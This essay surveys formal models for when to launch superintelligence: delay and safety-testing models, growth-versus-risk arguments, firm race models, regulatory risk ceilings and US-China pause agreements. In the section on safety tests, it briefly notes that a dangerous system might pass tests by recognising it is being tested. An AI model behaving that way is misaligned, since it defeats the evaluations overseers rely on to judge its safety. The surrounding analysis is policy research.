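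A moral parliament avoids the need to put all moral views on a single scale. The planner imagines an assembly in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain over what to do. Bostrom has this picture in mind when he describes the person-affecting stance as a possible caucus. The delegates might well settle on a wait of about 11 years, which would shorten the life expectancy of people alive today by about a tenth and secure three-quarters of the possible gain in long-term safety. Delegates for people alive today might also accept a longer wait in return for more spending on medicine, which would reduce deaths in the meantime. The weakness of the method is that the outcome depends on the bargaining rules, and there is no agreed set of rules.

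With a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent yearly progress, the recommended wait is at least 6.7 years under each of Bostrom's four objectives and under the impersonal one. People who hold different views among these can therefore all support a six-year wait without bargaining or settling their moral disagreement, and so can someone who is unsure which view is right.

If the figures for risk and progress are sound, the planners' agreement supports the policy but not their moral views, because the recommended dates would be the same whichever view was correct, or if all of them were mistaken. The planners also agree only for the years in which their recommendations overlap. By the end of the seventh year, one would want to launch, while another would want to wait three more decades.

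## How far do assumptions about risk and safety research change the date?

Planners with different values could all support a six-year wait, but only if research cuts launch risk by 10 percent every year. A different pattern of research can change the date by years even if the planner's values stay the same. Bostrom compares two patterns for a planner who discounts at 3 percent, expects life to be twice as good after launch and has a curvature of 0.26 in life-years. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the best wait is 8.4 years if research cuts the risk by a steady 10 percent a year, but 1.3 years if a capable system already exists and safety research on it progresses quickly at first and then slows.

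### Other shapes of safety progress

If safety research cuts launch risk by a steady 10 percent a year, risk takes 6.6 years to fall from 50 to 25 percent, and just as long to fall from 2 to 1 percent. There is no evidence that safety research reduces risk at a constant rate. Modellers assume it does because this keeps the algebra short and gives a risk threshold that doesn't depend on the starting risk.

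The planner's rule works for other curves too. If $p(t)$ is any smooth path of launch risk, waiting a little longer raises life expectancy as long as

$$-p'(t)+m_1 > m_0\,\bigl(1-p(t)\bigr).$$

This condition replaces $rp$ in the earlier one with $-p'(t)$, the speed at which launch risk is falling. The table applies it to four curves, using the basic model's death rates. In the first three rows, $r$ is 0.1054, the value used earlier for 10 percent a year.

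| Shape of progress | Launch risk after $t$ years | When to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | $p_0e^{-rt}$ | At 18.6% risk, from any higher start |
| Slowing | $p_0/(1+rt)$ | At 29% risk from a 50% start, and 37% from a 95% start |
| Steady, with a floor $f$ | $f+(p_0-f)e^{-rt}$ | At 26.7% risk if the floor is 10% |
| Late burst | $p_0$ until year $b$, then $p_0e^{-r(t-b)}$ | Either now or some time after year $b$ |

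The slowing curve fits a field that solves its easiest problems first. Progress is half as fast after nine and a half years as at the start. A planner who starts from a higher risk takes longer to reach any given level, and research has slowed more by then. It therefore makes sense for that planner to stop waiting at a higher risk than one who starts from a lower risk.

A floor represents danger that research cannot remove. Adding one makes the planner launch at a higher risk, because research reduces only the part of the risk above the floor.

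If safety progress comes in a late burst, a planner who looks only one year ahead can make a serious mistake. Suppose launch risk stays at 50 percent for five years and then halves every year. Launching today gives a life expectancy of 700 years and launching in a year gives about 684, so this planner would launch today. Launching after 8.9 years gives about 1,090. To find that later date, the planner has to compare launch dates over the whole period, and needs some reason to expect the burst.

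### Progress once the system exists

Bostrom's fuller model includes such a burst and separates the years until the technology is ready from any pause afterwards. Until the system is ready, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors, and launch risk falls by 5 or 10 percent a year. Once it is ready, they can run it under restrictions, probe its behaviour and use its abilities in their own research. Bostrom expects rapid gains at first and then diminishing returns.

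If $r_k$ is the rate of progress in period $k$ and $t_k$ is the time spent in it, launch risk is

$$p=p_0\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k r_kt_k\Bigr).$$

The next table shows the scenario in which the system is ready today. The thresholds come from the basic formula, without discounting, quality of life or curvature.

| Period after the system is ready | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Risk threshold | Risk at the end, from a 50% start |
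|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 2.0% | 35% |
| Fast | 1 year | 25% | 7.8% | 26% |
| Moderate | 5 years | 5% | 31.8% | 20% |
| Slow | No end | 2% | 53.7% | Keeps falling |

At the end of each period, the planner compares the remaining risk with the threshold for the next period. After the burst, risk is 35 percent, above the threshold of 7.8 percent, so the planner keeps waiting. After the fast year, risk is 26 percent, below the threshold of 31.8 percent, so the planner launches after a total pause of 1.3 years. In this scenario, the simple method gives the same pause as Bostrom's full calculation for all seven starting risks he tries, from 1 to 99 percent.

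Bostrom's table of pauses covers eight scenarios and seven starting risks, or 56 combinations. In 12 of them, the best plan is to launch as soon as the system is ready. In 32 of the other 44, the pause ends at exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the three points at which he assumes safety research slows down. The length of the pause therefore depends largely on the assumed schedule. If the period of fast research lasted two years instead of one, the planner with a 50 percent starting risk would wait 2.3 years.

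### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom also lets the planner shorten the years before the system is ready. If each of those years would bring 5 percent progress and the starting risk is 50 percent, the best plan is to get the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, whether it would otherwise have taken 5, 10 or 20 years to arrive. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then being prepared to slow down before putting it into full use.

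If the system takes 20 years to arrive and cannot be sped up, the planner launches after almost 21 years at a risk of about 10 percent, compared with 26 percent under the fast plan. The fast plan still ranks higher in the model because 41 percent of the people alive today would die during the longer wait. That figure assumes a constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year. If everyone died at 80 and the population were spread evenly over all ages, the share who die during the wait would be 26 percent.

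The advice also changes when the starting risk is very high. With a starting risk of 95 percent and five years of 5 percent progress before the system is ready, the planner uses all five years and then pauses for another five.

The result depends on the assumption that the burst begins only when the system is ready. If research cut risk by 10 percent a year throughout, a year of research before the system was ready would reduce risk as much as a year after. Only the total wait would matter, so there would be no reason to hurry before the system was ready and pause afterward. If research became harder once the system existed, perhaps because the system could hide its faults, the advice would be reversed.

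The model also assumes that the burst is just as large if the system arrives tomorrow as if it arrives in 20 years, and that a rushed system is no more dangerous at the start than one built slowly. Bostrom gives sensible reasons to expect a burst but no measurements of its size. Gan's model centers on uncertainty about how productive safety research will be.

### Tests that reveal how dangerous the system is

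Research can both make a system safer and show how safe it already is. The models above combine these effects in one rate of progress. Bostrom separates them in a model where the planner doesn't know the launch risk. When the system becomes ready, the risk is 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, and the planner considers all seven equally likely. Research then lowers the risk on the same schedule as before.

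Researchers run a new test each time research has cut the risk by 20 percent since the last test. The chance that the system fails the test equals its current launch risk. Suppose $\pi_i$ is the planner's probability for risk level $i$ and $r_i$ is the current risk at that level. The planner multiplies each $\pi_i$ by $1-r_i$ after a pass or by $r_i$ after a failure, then rescales the results to sum to one.

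The first test comes a little over two months after the system is ready. By then, the average risk across the seven levels has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. If the system passes, the average drops to 24 percent because the safer levels become more likely. If it fails, the average rises to 64 percent.

The planner decides whether to launch or wait about every 18 days. Bostrom solves the model by working backwards from the last possible date, so that each decision takes account of what later tests might reveal. The solution is a policy, a rule that gives a decision for every date and set of beliefs. It can't be a single date, because the planner should launch earlier after a run of passes than after a run of failures.

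In the scenario where the system is ready today and the moderate period brings 5 percent progress, the policy leads to an average delay of 1.4 years if the true starting risk is 1 percent, 4.9 years if it is 50 percent, and 8.9 years if it is 99 percent. The planner never learns the true risk, but the tests bring its estimate closer.

Testing can also raise the average launch risk. Bostrom compares the policy with the best fixed pause for a planner who has the same initial beliefs but runs no tests. In the scenario just described, tests delay the average launch from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lower the average risk from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. If the moderate period brings 10 percent progress instead, tests bring the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Expected utility rises in both cases, by 3.6 and 3 percent. In the second case, the planner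 gains by launching sooner when tests suggest a system is safe enough.

Testing helps much less when little risk remains. After 20 years of 10 percent progress, tests raise expected utility by only 0.06 percent. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that tests are rare and not very sensitive. On the slower schedule, the planner gets only four tests in the first six years. A system with a 20 percent launch risk would have at least an 80 percent chance of passing each test, so the tests are better at exposing a very dangerous system than at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

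The formula also assumes that test results are independent. A dangerous system that passes one test because it recognizes that it is being tested will probably pass the next for the same reason, and a run of passes would then be much weaker evidence than the model assumes. The equal weights on the seven starting levels also affect the date, because three of those levels are 80 percent or higher. A planner who thought those three unlikely would usually launch sooner.

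Bostrom points out that tests have value only if they can change the decision. If a company will keep to its announced launch date whatever the tests show, it should expect no gain from this part of the model.

### If death rates change during the wait

The calculations so far use a constant death rate before launch. That rate could rise if AI systems just short of superintelligence made wars or engineered pandemics more likely, or fall if medicine improved. Bostrom recalculates the best pause for the case where the rate changes suddenly when the system is ready. The table again shows the scenario in which the system is ready today and the moderate period brings 5 percent progress.

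| Death rate during the pause | Discount rate | From 20% risk | From 50% risk | From 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% a year, as now | 3% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| Doubles to 5% | 3% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 3% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 18 years |
| Falls to 0.07% | 1.5% | 5.1 years | 14.9 years | 33.8 years |

In the third row, medicine has already given everyone the 1,400-year life expectancy that superintelligence would bring in the model. The planner still launches eventually, partly because life after launch is twice as good and partly because of impatience. With hardly anyone dying, the 3 percent discount rate becomes the main reason not to wait. Halving that rate more than doubles the pause when the starting risk is 50 percent.

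People may have reason to wait even before the medicine arrives. Bostrom imagines that they become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch would then mean five years of deaths at the present rate and 45 years at about a tenth of it. That is less than ten years' worth of deaths at today's rate, and the wait would allow 50 years of safety research.

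He still expects that a sudden change would more likely be for the worse, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. One reader objected that the paper models safety research in detail but treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side case and never estimates how likely it is. Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait, but said that progress had been slow so far. He also said that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he counts as another reason to pause late rather than early.

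We can test the objection by adding a medical breakthrough to the basic model. Suppose it has a constant hazard rate $b$ and would cut the death rate to 0.07 percent without superintelligence. A planner who waits then has an extra chance of avoiding the launch risk altogether, and the threshold becomes

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r+b}.$$

The breakthrough lowers the threshold just as faster safety research would. If $b$ is 2 percent a year, the chance of a breakthrough within 20 years is about one in three. With a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent yearly safety progress, the best wait grows from 9.4 to 10.7 years, so leaving medicine out makes little difference. But with 1 percent yearly progress, the best wait grows from zero to 12.5 years. The objection is therefore strongest against the advice to launch at once because safety research is slow, since even a modest chance of progress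 in medicine is then a good reason to wait.

### Can faster development lower the total risk?

In Bostrom's basic model, safety improves with time, so launching earlier is always riskier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner question this link. They study existential risk from technology as a whole rather than from a single launch.

Their first model contains only state hazard. The yearly hazard $\delta(A)$ depends on the level of technology, $A$. If $\dot A$ is the speed at which technology advances, the total hazard is

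$$X=\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,$$

and the chance of never having a catastrophe is $e^{-X}$. Speed appears in the denominator because a world that moves faster spends less time at each level. If crossing a dangerous stretch of technology takes 50 years at a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, the risk is 9.5 percent. Crossing it in 25 years lowers the risk to 4.9 percent.

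If the hazard never falls close to zero, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed, so moving faster cannot make it more likely. If the hazard falls fast enough for $X$ to be finite, moving faster lowers the risk. Stopping is the worst choice in this model because the present hazard then lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The yearly hazard might be lower than today's, but humanity would have to repeat the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century.

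Their second argument, as in Jones's model, is that richer people care more about survival relative to extra consumption, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard can then rise at first and fall later, as pollution may do when a country grows richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes people rich enough to insist on strict safety rules sooner, so the argument does not support opposing such rules.

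In their worked example, the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year, it starts to fall in about 25 years, and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the inputs to make the curve easy to see, so the date of the peak is not a forecast.

### When each step is dangerous

A risky experiment or the release of a new kind of system creates step hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard grow in proportion to $\dot A^{\zeta}$, where $\dot A$ is the speed of progress and $\zeta$ describes how strongly the hazard responds to it. Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by $2^{\zeta}$ but halves the time needed to reach a given level, so if safety policy doesn't change, it multiplies the total hazard on the way by $2^{\zeta-1}$.

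If $\zeta$ is 1, as in Jones's models, each advance carries the same danger at any speed, so moving faster doesn't change the total danger. If $\zeta$ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total danger. This could happen if several teams run risky experiments at once and nobody has time to learn from one before starting the next. If $\zeta$ is one half, doubling the speed cuts the total danger by about 30 percent.

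Real technology probably creates both kinds of hazard. Suppose that crossing a stretch of technology at today's speed brings a total state hazard of $a$ and a total step hazard of $c$, and that $\zeta$ is 2. At $v$ times today's speed, the total is

$$\frac{a}{v}+cv,$$

which is lowest when $v=\sqrt{a/c}$. If the state hazard is four times the step hazard, the safest speed is twice today's. If it is a quarter of the step hazard, the safest speed is half of today's. Both cases fit the newer version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. A passage from it that appears in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, explains that the safest rate of growth may be finite but stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". This rules out stopping forever as the safest choice, but it doesn't show that the present pace is too slow.

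Acceleration can look better when a model includes safety policy. In the 2024 version of the paper, once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk for values of $\zeta$ well above 1, up to a limit of 5 with the other inputs from the worked example. But in the formula, one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. Other measures, such as protective equipment, have to be bought again for every laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula gives too much weight to the first kind.

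### When the argument for speed fails

The argument can fail if the response to speed is steep, or if technology speeds up while protection does not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of the second case in which the hazard is $A_tx_t$, and $x_t=(1+t)^{-2}$ represents safety measures that improve on a fixed schedule. If technology $A_t$ grows like $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If it grows like $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

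The argument from wealth requires people to notice the danger and respond well. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that AI systems' values may become fixed before anyone realizes that growing consumption raises the risk. People might then underestimate the danger and never take the protective measures that the falling part of the curve depends on. If utility is logarithmic or less curved, even the best policy does not reduce the hazard fast enough, because people still want more consumption so strongly, and catastrophe is eventually certain. With less than logarithmic curvature, faster growth can also bring catastrophe sooner.

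Another objection concerns how far ahead the planner looks. A critic in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a discussion of an earlier version of the paper, argued that if today's risk is low and the coming peak is very high, standing still might be better than climbing the "risk mountain". Suppose standing still carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, while going on means 50 years at 2 percent followed by complete safety. Over 200 years, the cumulative risk is 18 percent for standing still and 63 percent for going on. The two are equal after 1,000 years, and beyond that standing still is more dangerous. The critic is therefore right if the planner cares mainly about the next few centuries, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right if the goal is for humanity to last indefinitely.

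For a launch of superintelligence, the main uncertainty is whether safety improves with time or with technology. In Bostrom's basic model, safety improves by the same proportion each year, however fast capabilities grow. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's first model, safety improves only as technology advances, so delay prolongs the danger. Bostrom's fuller model combines the two, with safety research progressing slowly until there is a finished system to study and quickly once there is. The history of safety research could provide some evidence. If most past advances came soon after researchers gained access to more capable systems, that would support developing superintelligence quickly and pausing before launch. If they came from years of work that did not need such systems, a slower approach would be safer.

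## What changes when rivals, regulators and imperfect pauses are added?

Bostrom admits that his models treat the launch date as if the world could simply set it. But a company that waits may lose customers to a competitor, and a government that waits may see another country launch first. When several actors choose at once, the launch may happen on a date none of them wanted. OpenAI argues in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that no single lab should decide the pace of AI.

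A small change to Bostrom's basic model shows how much a rival can matter. Suppose a rival has a constant hazard $b$ of launching first, and its system would always be $k$ times as likely to cause the catastrophe. If the planner counts only life-years and doesn't care who launches, the risk threshold becomes

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r-b(k-1)}.$$

With 10 percent yearly safety progress, a rival with a 5 percent hazard and twice the planner's risk raises the threshold from 18.6 to 30.2 percent. This cuts the best wait from 9.4 years to 4.8 when the starting risk is 50 percent. If the rival's risk equals the planner's ($k = 1$), the best wait doesn't change, because life expectancy is the same whichever of them launches.

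This rival is still too simple, because its chance of launching stays the same whatever the planner does. Real competitors react to each other.

### Why competitors release early

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms that each choose when to release an AI system. Longer development improves a system, quickly at first and then more slowly, and reduces the harm it would do to society. The first firm to release gets a share $\alpha > 1/2$ of the market and earns $\alpha V(t)$, where $V(t)$ is the discounted value of the whole market for a system released at time $t$.

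A firm with no competitor would release at the date $t_M$ that makes $V$ as large as possible. With two firms, each gains by moving just ahead of the other. If both plan to release in month 40, one of them can switch to month 39 and take the larger share at almost no cost in quality. The other would then prefer month 38. This undercutting stops at the date $t^*$ when leading is worth no more than letting the rival lead and releasing a better system later:

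$$\alpha V(t^*)=(1-\alpha)V(t_M).$$

In Qi's worked example, quality after $t$ years is $1-e^{-\gamma t}$. If $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the discount rate is 5 percent, a single firm waits 4.8 years to release. With two firms, the first release comes after 1.4 years if the leader gets 60 percent of the market, and after seven months if it gets 75 percent.

Qi concludes that both firms release at $t^*$, but this does not fit the equation. A firm that shares the market equally at $t^*$ earns less than one that waits until $t_M$, so it is more plausible that one firm releases early and the other late. The first release still comes too early, which is the result that matters for safety.

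A minimum quality standard solves the problem in this model because neither firm can undercut the other by releasing a worse system. Qi also claims that a compulsory waiting period backfires, but the assumptions don't support this. Regulators freeze the system when a firm submits it, and Qi has firms submit earlier by exactly the length of the wait, so that they release a worse system on the same date. But if both firms must wait equally long, the wait reduces every possible profit by the same proportion, so the best submission date stays the same. The wait therefore delays the release without making the system any safer, because the modelled benefit of a delay depends on developers being able to use the time.

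Qi cites Anthropic as a real example of the pressure on firms. In February 2026, the company dropped its commitment to pause whenever its safety measures lagged behind its models' capabilities. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs continued.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to build AGI first, but its AGI is more dangerous. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts less into safety and more into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

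They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, perhaps because a rival's AGI would expose them to the same danger without giving them the prize. Below that size, firms can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments and a cautious public developer can each help in some settings.

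These results suggest that in a race, the rate of safety progress, which Bostrom treats as a fixed input, depends partly on competition. A law that held back the leader while several other firms caught up could therefore slow the safety research that the delay was supposed to allow.

### Four proposals for slowing AI companies

Regulators could change these incentives by limiting how AI companies use their computing power. The AI Futures Project suggests four ways to set the pace of AI development at the leading US companies.

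| Proposal | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause improvements to the most advanced models | All compute goes to serving customers | Companies could prepare training data for later use |
| Set minimum shares of compute | 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research | Safety research can also make AI more capable |
| Allow only older models to help with AI research | Models must be at least nine months old | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
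| Cap the risk that each company creates | 1 percent existential risk a month | Outside assessors must estimate the risk under pressure from companies |

The project would start with the simplest measures and use only one of the middle two. It prefers the risk cap if regulators can run it well, because companies could then advance whenever they showed that doing so was safe. Minimum compute shares are easier to check, but most of the extra time they create comes while AI is still fairly weak. The project would rather slow development late, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research.

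The publication rule is meant to stop companies from passing off other work as safety research. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost and then have to share the results with its competitors.

### Can a regulator promise both safety and speed?

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan turns these proposals into a model of a regulator who promises to cap the monthly hazard of catastrophe and to let no stage of development come more than 12 months late. The deadline is 12 months because a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The main inputs, including the 75 percent risk at full speed, are the AI Futures Project's judgments, offered "for the sake of example", and not measurements.

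A lab divides its compute among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. If $F$ is capability and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, the hazard is

$$\lambda=\bigl(h(F)+k(F)\,\dot F\bigr)\,e^{-S}.$$

The term with $h$ is state hazard and the term with $k$ is step hazard. Safety knowledge reduces both in the same proportion. Adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves the hazard of every later system.

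Gan sets a ceiling of 0.0492 a month on the combined hazard from three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final system would create a hazard of 2.82 a month just by existing, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. This takes 17.2 months if the lab puts all its compute into safety and research is as productive as the scenario assumes.

The deadline allows 30 months in total, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, even spending all 30 months on safety research wouldn't be enough, and a regulator couldn't keep both promises under any rule. A regulator who can't rule out research being half as productive as assumed therefore shouldn't make both.

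### Learning first, then replaying development

Gan proposes a plan called learn-then-replay. For 12 months, the lab uses all its compute for safety research and doesn't make its AI more capable. It then follows the same development path it would have taken at full speed, one year late.

The plan works because compute doubles every six months, so the lab has four times as much after the year of learning. It can then repeat the original development with one-eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Under this plan, the lab can keep both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. No rule can succeed below 57 percent, and Gan doesn't know whether another rule would succeed between 57 and 69 percent.

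At 69 percent productivity, the plan leaves an 8 percent risk of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the original scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. That average does not show that they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The model does not cover whether a company could survive that long without sales or would obey the rule.

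With better evidence about safety research, customers would lose less service under the promises. If the regulator could be sure that research was at least as productive as assumed, the lab could learn for 7.5 months and keep serving customers during the replay. Customers would then lose 4.1 percent of five-year services, and the risk at the assumed productivity would again be about 8 percent.

The ceiling alone guarantees much less safety than this. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the original risk at full speed. The plan is much safer because its hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of that time.

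The plan also assumes that lessons from early systems will help protect people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the final stage, the plan would fail even if research were as productive as assumed. This is a serious weakness because the final system may work quite differently from the one researchers studied during the year of learning.

### A short pause or the whole lead?

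Gan finds that if the only goal is to minimize the risk of catastrophe, and development follows the same path after any pause, the best pause is either none at all or one that uses the whole lead over the rival. For a pause at the start with the usual amount of safety research, Gan's formula gives a risk of 66 percent if the pause lasts three months, 57 percent if it lasts six and 40 percent if it lasts 12.

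Bostrom recommends a short pause, but that pause lasts 1.3 years in his scenario where the system is ready today and the starting risk is 50 percent. That is longer than the 12-month lead in Gan's scenario, so a planner with Bostrom's assumptions and a 12-month lead would also use all of it.

Gan and Bostrom would disagree if the lead were several years, mainly because they make different assumptions about safety research. In Gan's scenario, research removes 8.3 percent of the remaining hazard every month, or about 64 percent a year, for as long as the pause lasts. Bostrom assumes a similar rate for only 3.6 months, after which progress slows sharply. With Gan's rate and a starting risk of 75 percent, Bostrom's basic model gives a wait of 3.4 years. His case for a short pause therefore depends heavily on research soon becoming harder.

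Bostrom and Gan also count the losses from delay differently. Bostrom includes the deaths that occur during a pause and gives less weight to later benefits. Gan reports lost services separately and doesn't weigh them against the risk. If Gan's model counted a fixed loss for each month of delay, the best pause could end before the lead ran out, because each extra month adds less safety than the one before.

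Bostrom and Gan disagree more deeply about when to pause. Bostrom would pause once the system is ready, but in Gan's basic scenario it is best to pause at the start. Gan tests two changes that favour waiting. If safety research triples in productivity as AI improves, pausing at the start is still best. If half of early safety knowledge is later lost, the best time moves only to month 2.1. With both changes, it moves to month 9.2 of 18, and pausing then leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

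A late pause looks worse in Gan's model than in Bostrom's because AI is already dangerous inside the lab. Once development has run at full speed for 15.9 months, a pause with the usual amount of safety research raises the total risk. Holding a system just short of the final level would carry more than a 40 percent risk in the first month. In Bostrom's model, a finished system cannot cause the catastrophe until someone launches it. Evidence about whether developers can safely contain such a system would therefore do more to settle the disagreement than better estimates of death rates.

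### How long can rivals hold back together?

A pause could last longer than the leader's lead if the rival paused too. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario, the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how long such an agreement could hold if either country could cheat.

The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops, because 81 percent of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. During a joint pause, neither country improves its AI but both keep adding chips, so a secret programme runs faster the later it starts. The follower could catch up in 12 months if it started such a programme when the pause began, in 8.6 months if it started after one year and in 5.7 months after two, even though the visible gap between the countries would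 not have changed.

Gan combines this shrinking window with a game. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances alone without the other responding in time. If inspectors discover a secret programme at a rate of $m$ a month and the window is $w$ months, a cheat goes undetected with probability $e^{-mw}$. A cheat who is caught ends up in a race. Pausing is therefore at least as good as cheating when

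$$2.5\geq 3.2\,e^{-mw}+1\cdot\bigl(1-e^{-mw}\bigr),\quad\text{or}\quad m\geq\frac{0.383}{w}.$$

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by $27m$, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from pausing together instead of racing, so $m$ can be at most 0.056. The two conditions can both hold only if the window is at least 6.9 months, and the window shrinks to that length after 18.9 months.

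Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. If both countries also commit to the same safety research and can verify it, the agreement lasts until month 25.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so the two countries could not reach an agreement without cheaper monitoring. IFP, a US policy institute, recommends using the US-China AI dialogue to prepare verification measures.

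The monitoring in this model discourages cheating but doesn't reliably prevent it. At the start of the pause, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to make cheating not worthwhile. A government that cheated anyway, perhaps because it misjudged the payoffs, would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding.

The exact months are not very reliable because Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence. When Gan replaces the chosen risks with those from the development scenario, the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart after catching someone cheating, so its threat to restart doesn't deter cheating. The finding that the window shrinks is more robust because it depends only on capabilities being frozen while research capacity grows. An agreement that also limited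 new chips could therefore make the window shrink more slowly.

The game also assumes that overtaking the paused leader gives the follower a decisive advantage. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that overtakes the leader still reaches the final level after the leader, who restarts on schedule. Cheating would therefore benefit the follower only if a temporary lead were valuable in itself.

### When one country's rules raise the global risk

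A rule that makes one country's AI safer can make the world more dangerous if a rival keeps racing. In Gan's simulation, a risk ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in development, which gives the follower time to catch up while both have very dangerous systems. Requiring the leader to use older models for AI research has a similar effect, raising the global risk to 87 percent.

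Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly. With minimums of 5 percent for improving AI and 25 percent for safety, the global risk falls to 41 percent. This is some evidence against the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late. That may be better when the leader can stay ahead, but the simulation suggests that it can be worse when the follower is close.

These figures depend on what happens when the first country reaches the final level. Gan's main version assumes that the danger from both programmes ends at that point, for example because the first country can defend everyone against the other's AI. A joint 24-month pause then leaves a 7 percent risk. If the follower's programme instead stays dangerous until it reaches the same level, the risk after the same pause is 79 percent. Nothing in the model favours either assumption, so the two figures should be quoted together.

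### How real pauses differ from modelled delays

In a simple timing model, a delay gives researchers more time, changes little else and ends on the chosen date. Bostrom lists 14 ways a real pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. The table groups them and shows what a model would need in order to account for each.

| What could go wrong | What a model would need |
|---|---|
| Work continues in secret, in less careful countries or in the military | The speed and safety of other developers after the leader stops |
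| Countries cheat, accuse each other of cheating or compete harder | The chance of detection and each country's response |
| Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances in a sudden jump afterwards | Growth in compute, and how danger rises with speed |
| People spend longer exposed to existing AI and other risks, or a recession leads to conflict | A background hazard that can rise during the pause |
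| Companies fill in forms instead of making AI safer | A rate of safety progress that depends on the rules |
| A pause comes too early, or no disaster follows the warnings, so people ignore later ones | The effect of today's decision on later pauses |
| Some campaigners turn violent, or the industry unites against safety research | The effect of politics on safety work |
| The pause becomes permanent, or its enforcement leads to authoritarian rule | The chance that the pause does not end as planned |

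In Bostrom's basic model, with a starting risk of 50 percent and 10 percent yearly safety progress, waiting 9.4 years raises life expectancy from 700 to about 910 years. If we add a chance that the pause becomes permanent and leaves people with their present 40 years, waiting is still better than launching immediately as long as that chance is below 24 percent. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait adds less than one year of life expectancy, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of permanence outweighs the benefit.

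The sudden jump after a pause is harder to assess. Gan finds that if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points, because the lab restarts with more compute and spends less time at each dangerous level. This result assumes that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If it rises more than proportionally, a pause followed by a jump could raise the total risk.

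Bostrom also mentions some benefits. Even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research and lead governments to prepare more seriously. The AI Futures Project adds that slowing US companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less advanced technology to copy or steal. Bostrom gives no probabilities for the harms or the benefits, so his much longer list of harms is not evidence that a pause would do more harm than good.

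The likely harms also depend on who pauses. Bostrom thinks a pause by the leading company is relatively attractive, because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But the leading companies are only months apart, so such a pause would be short. A government moratorium could last longer, but it might push work into the military or stay in place too long. A worldwide ban with strict inspections would leave fewer places to continue the work in secret, but it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited deal in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

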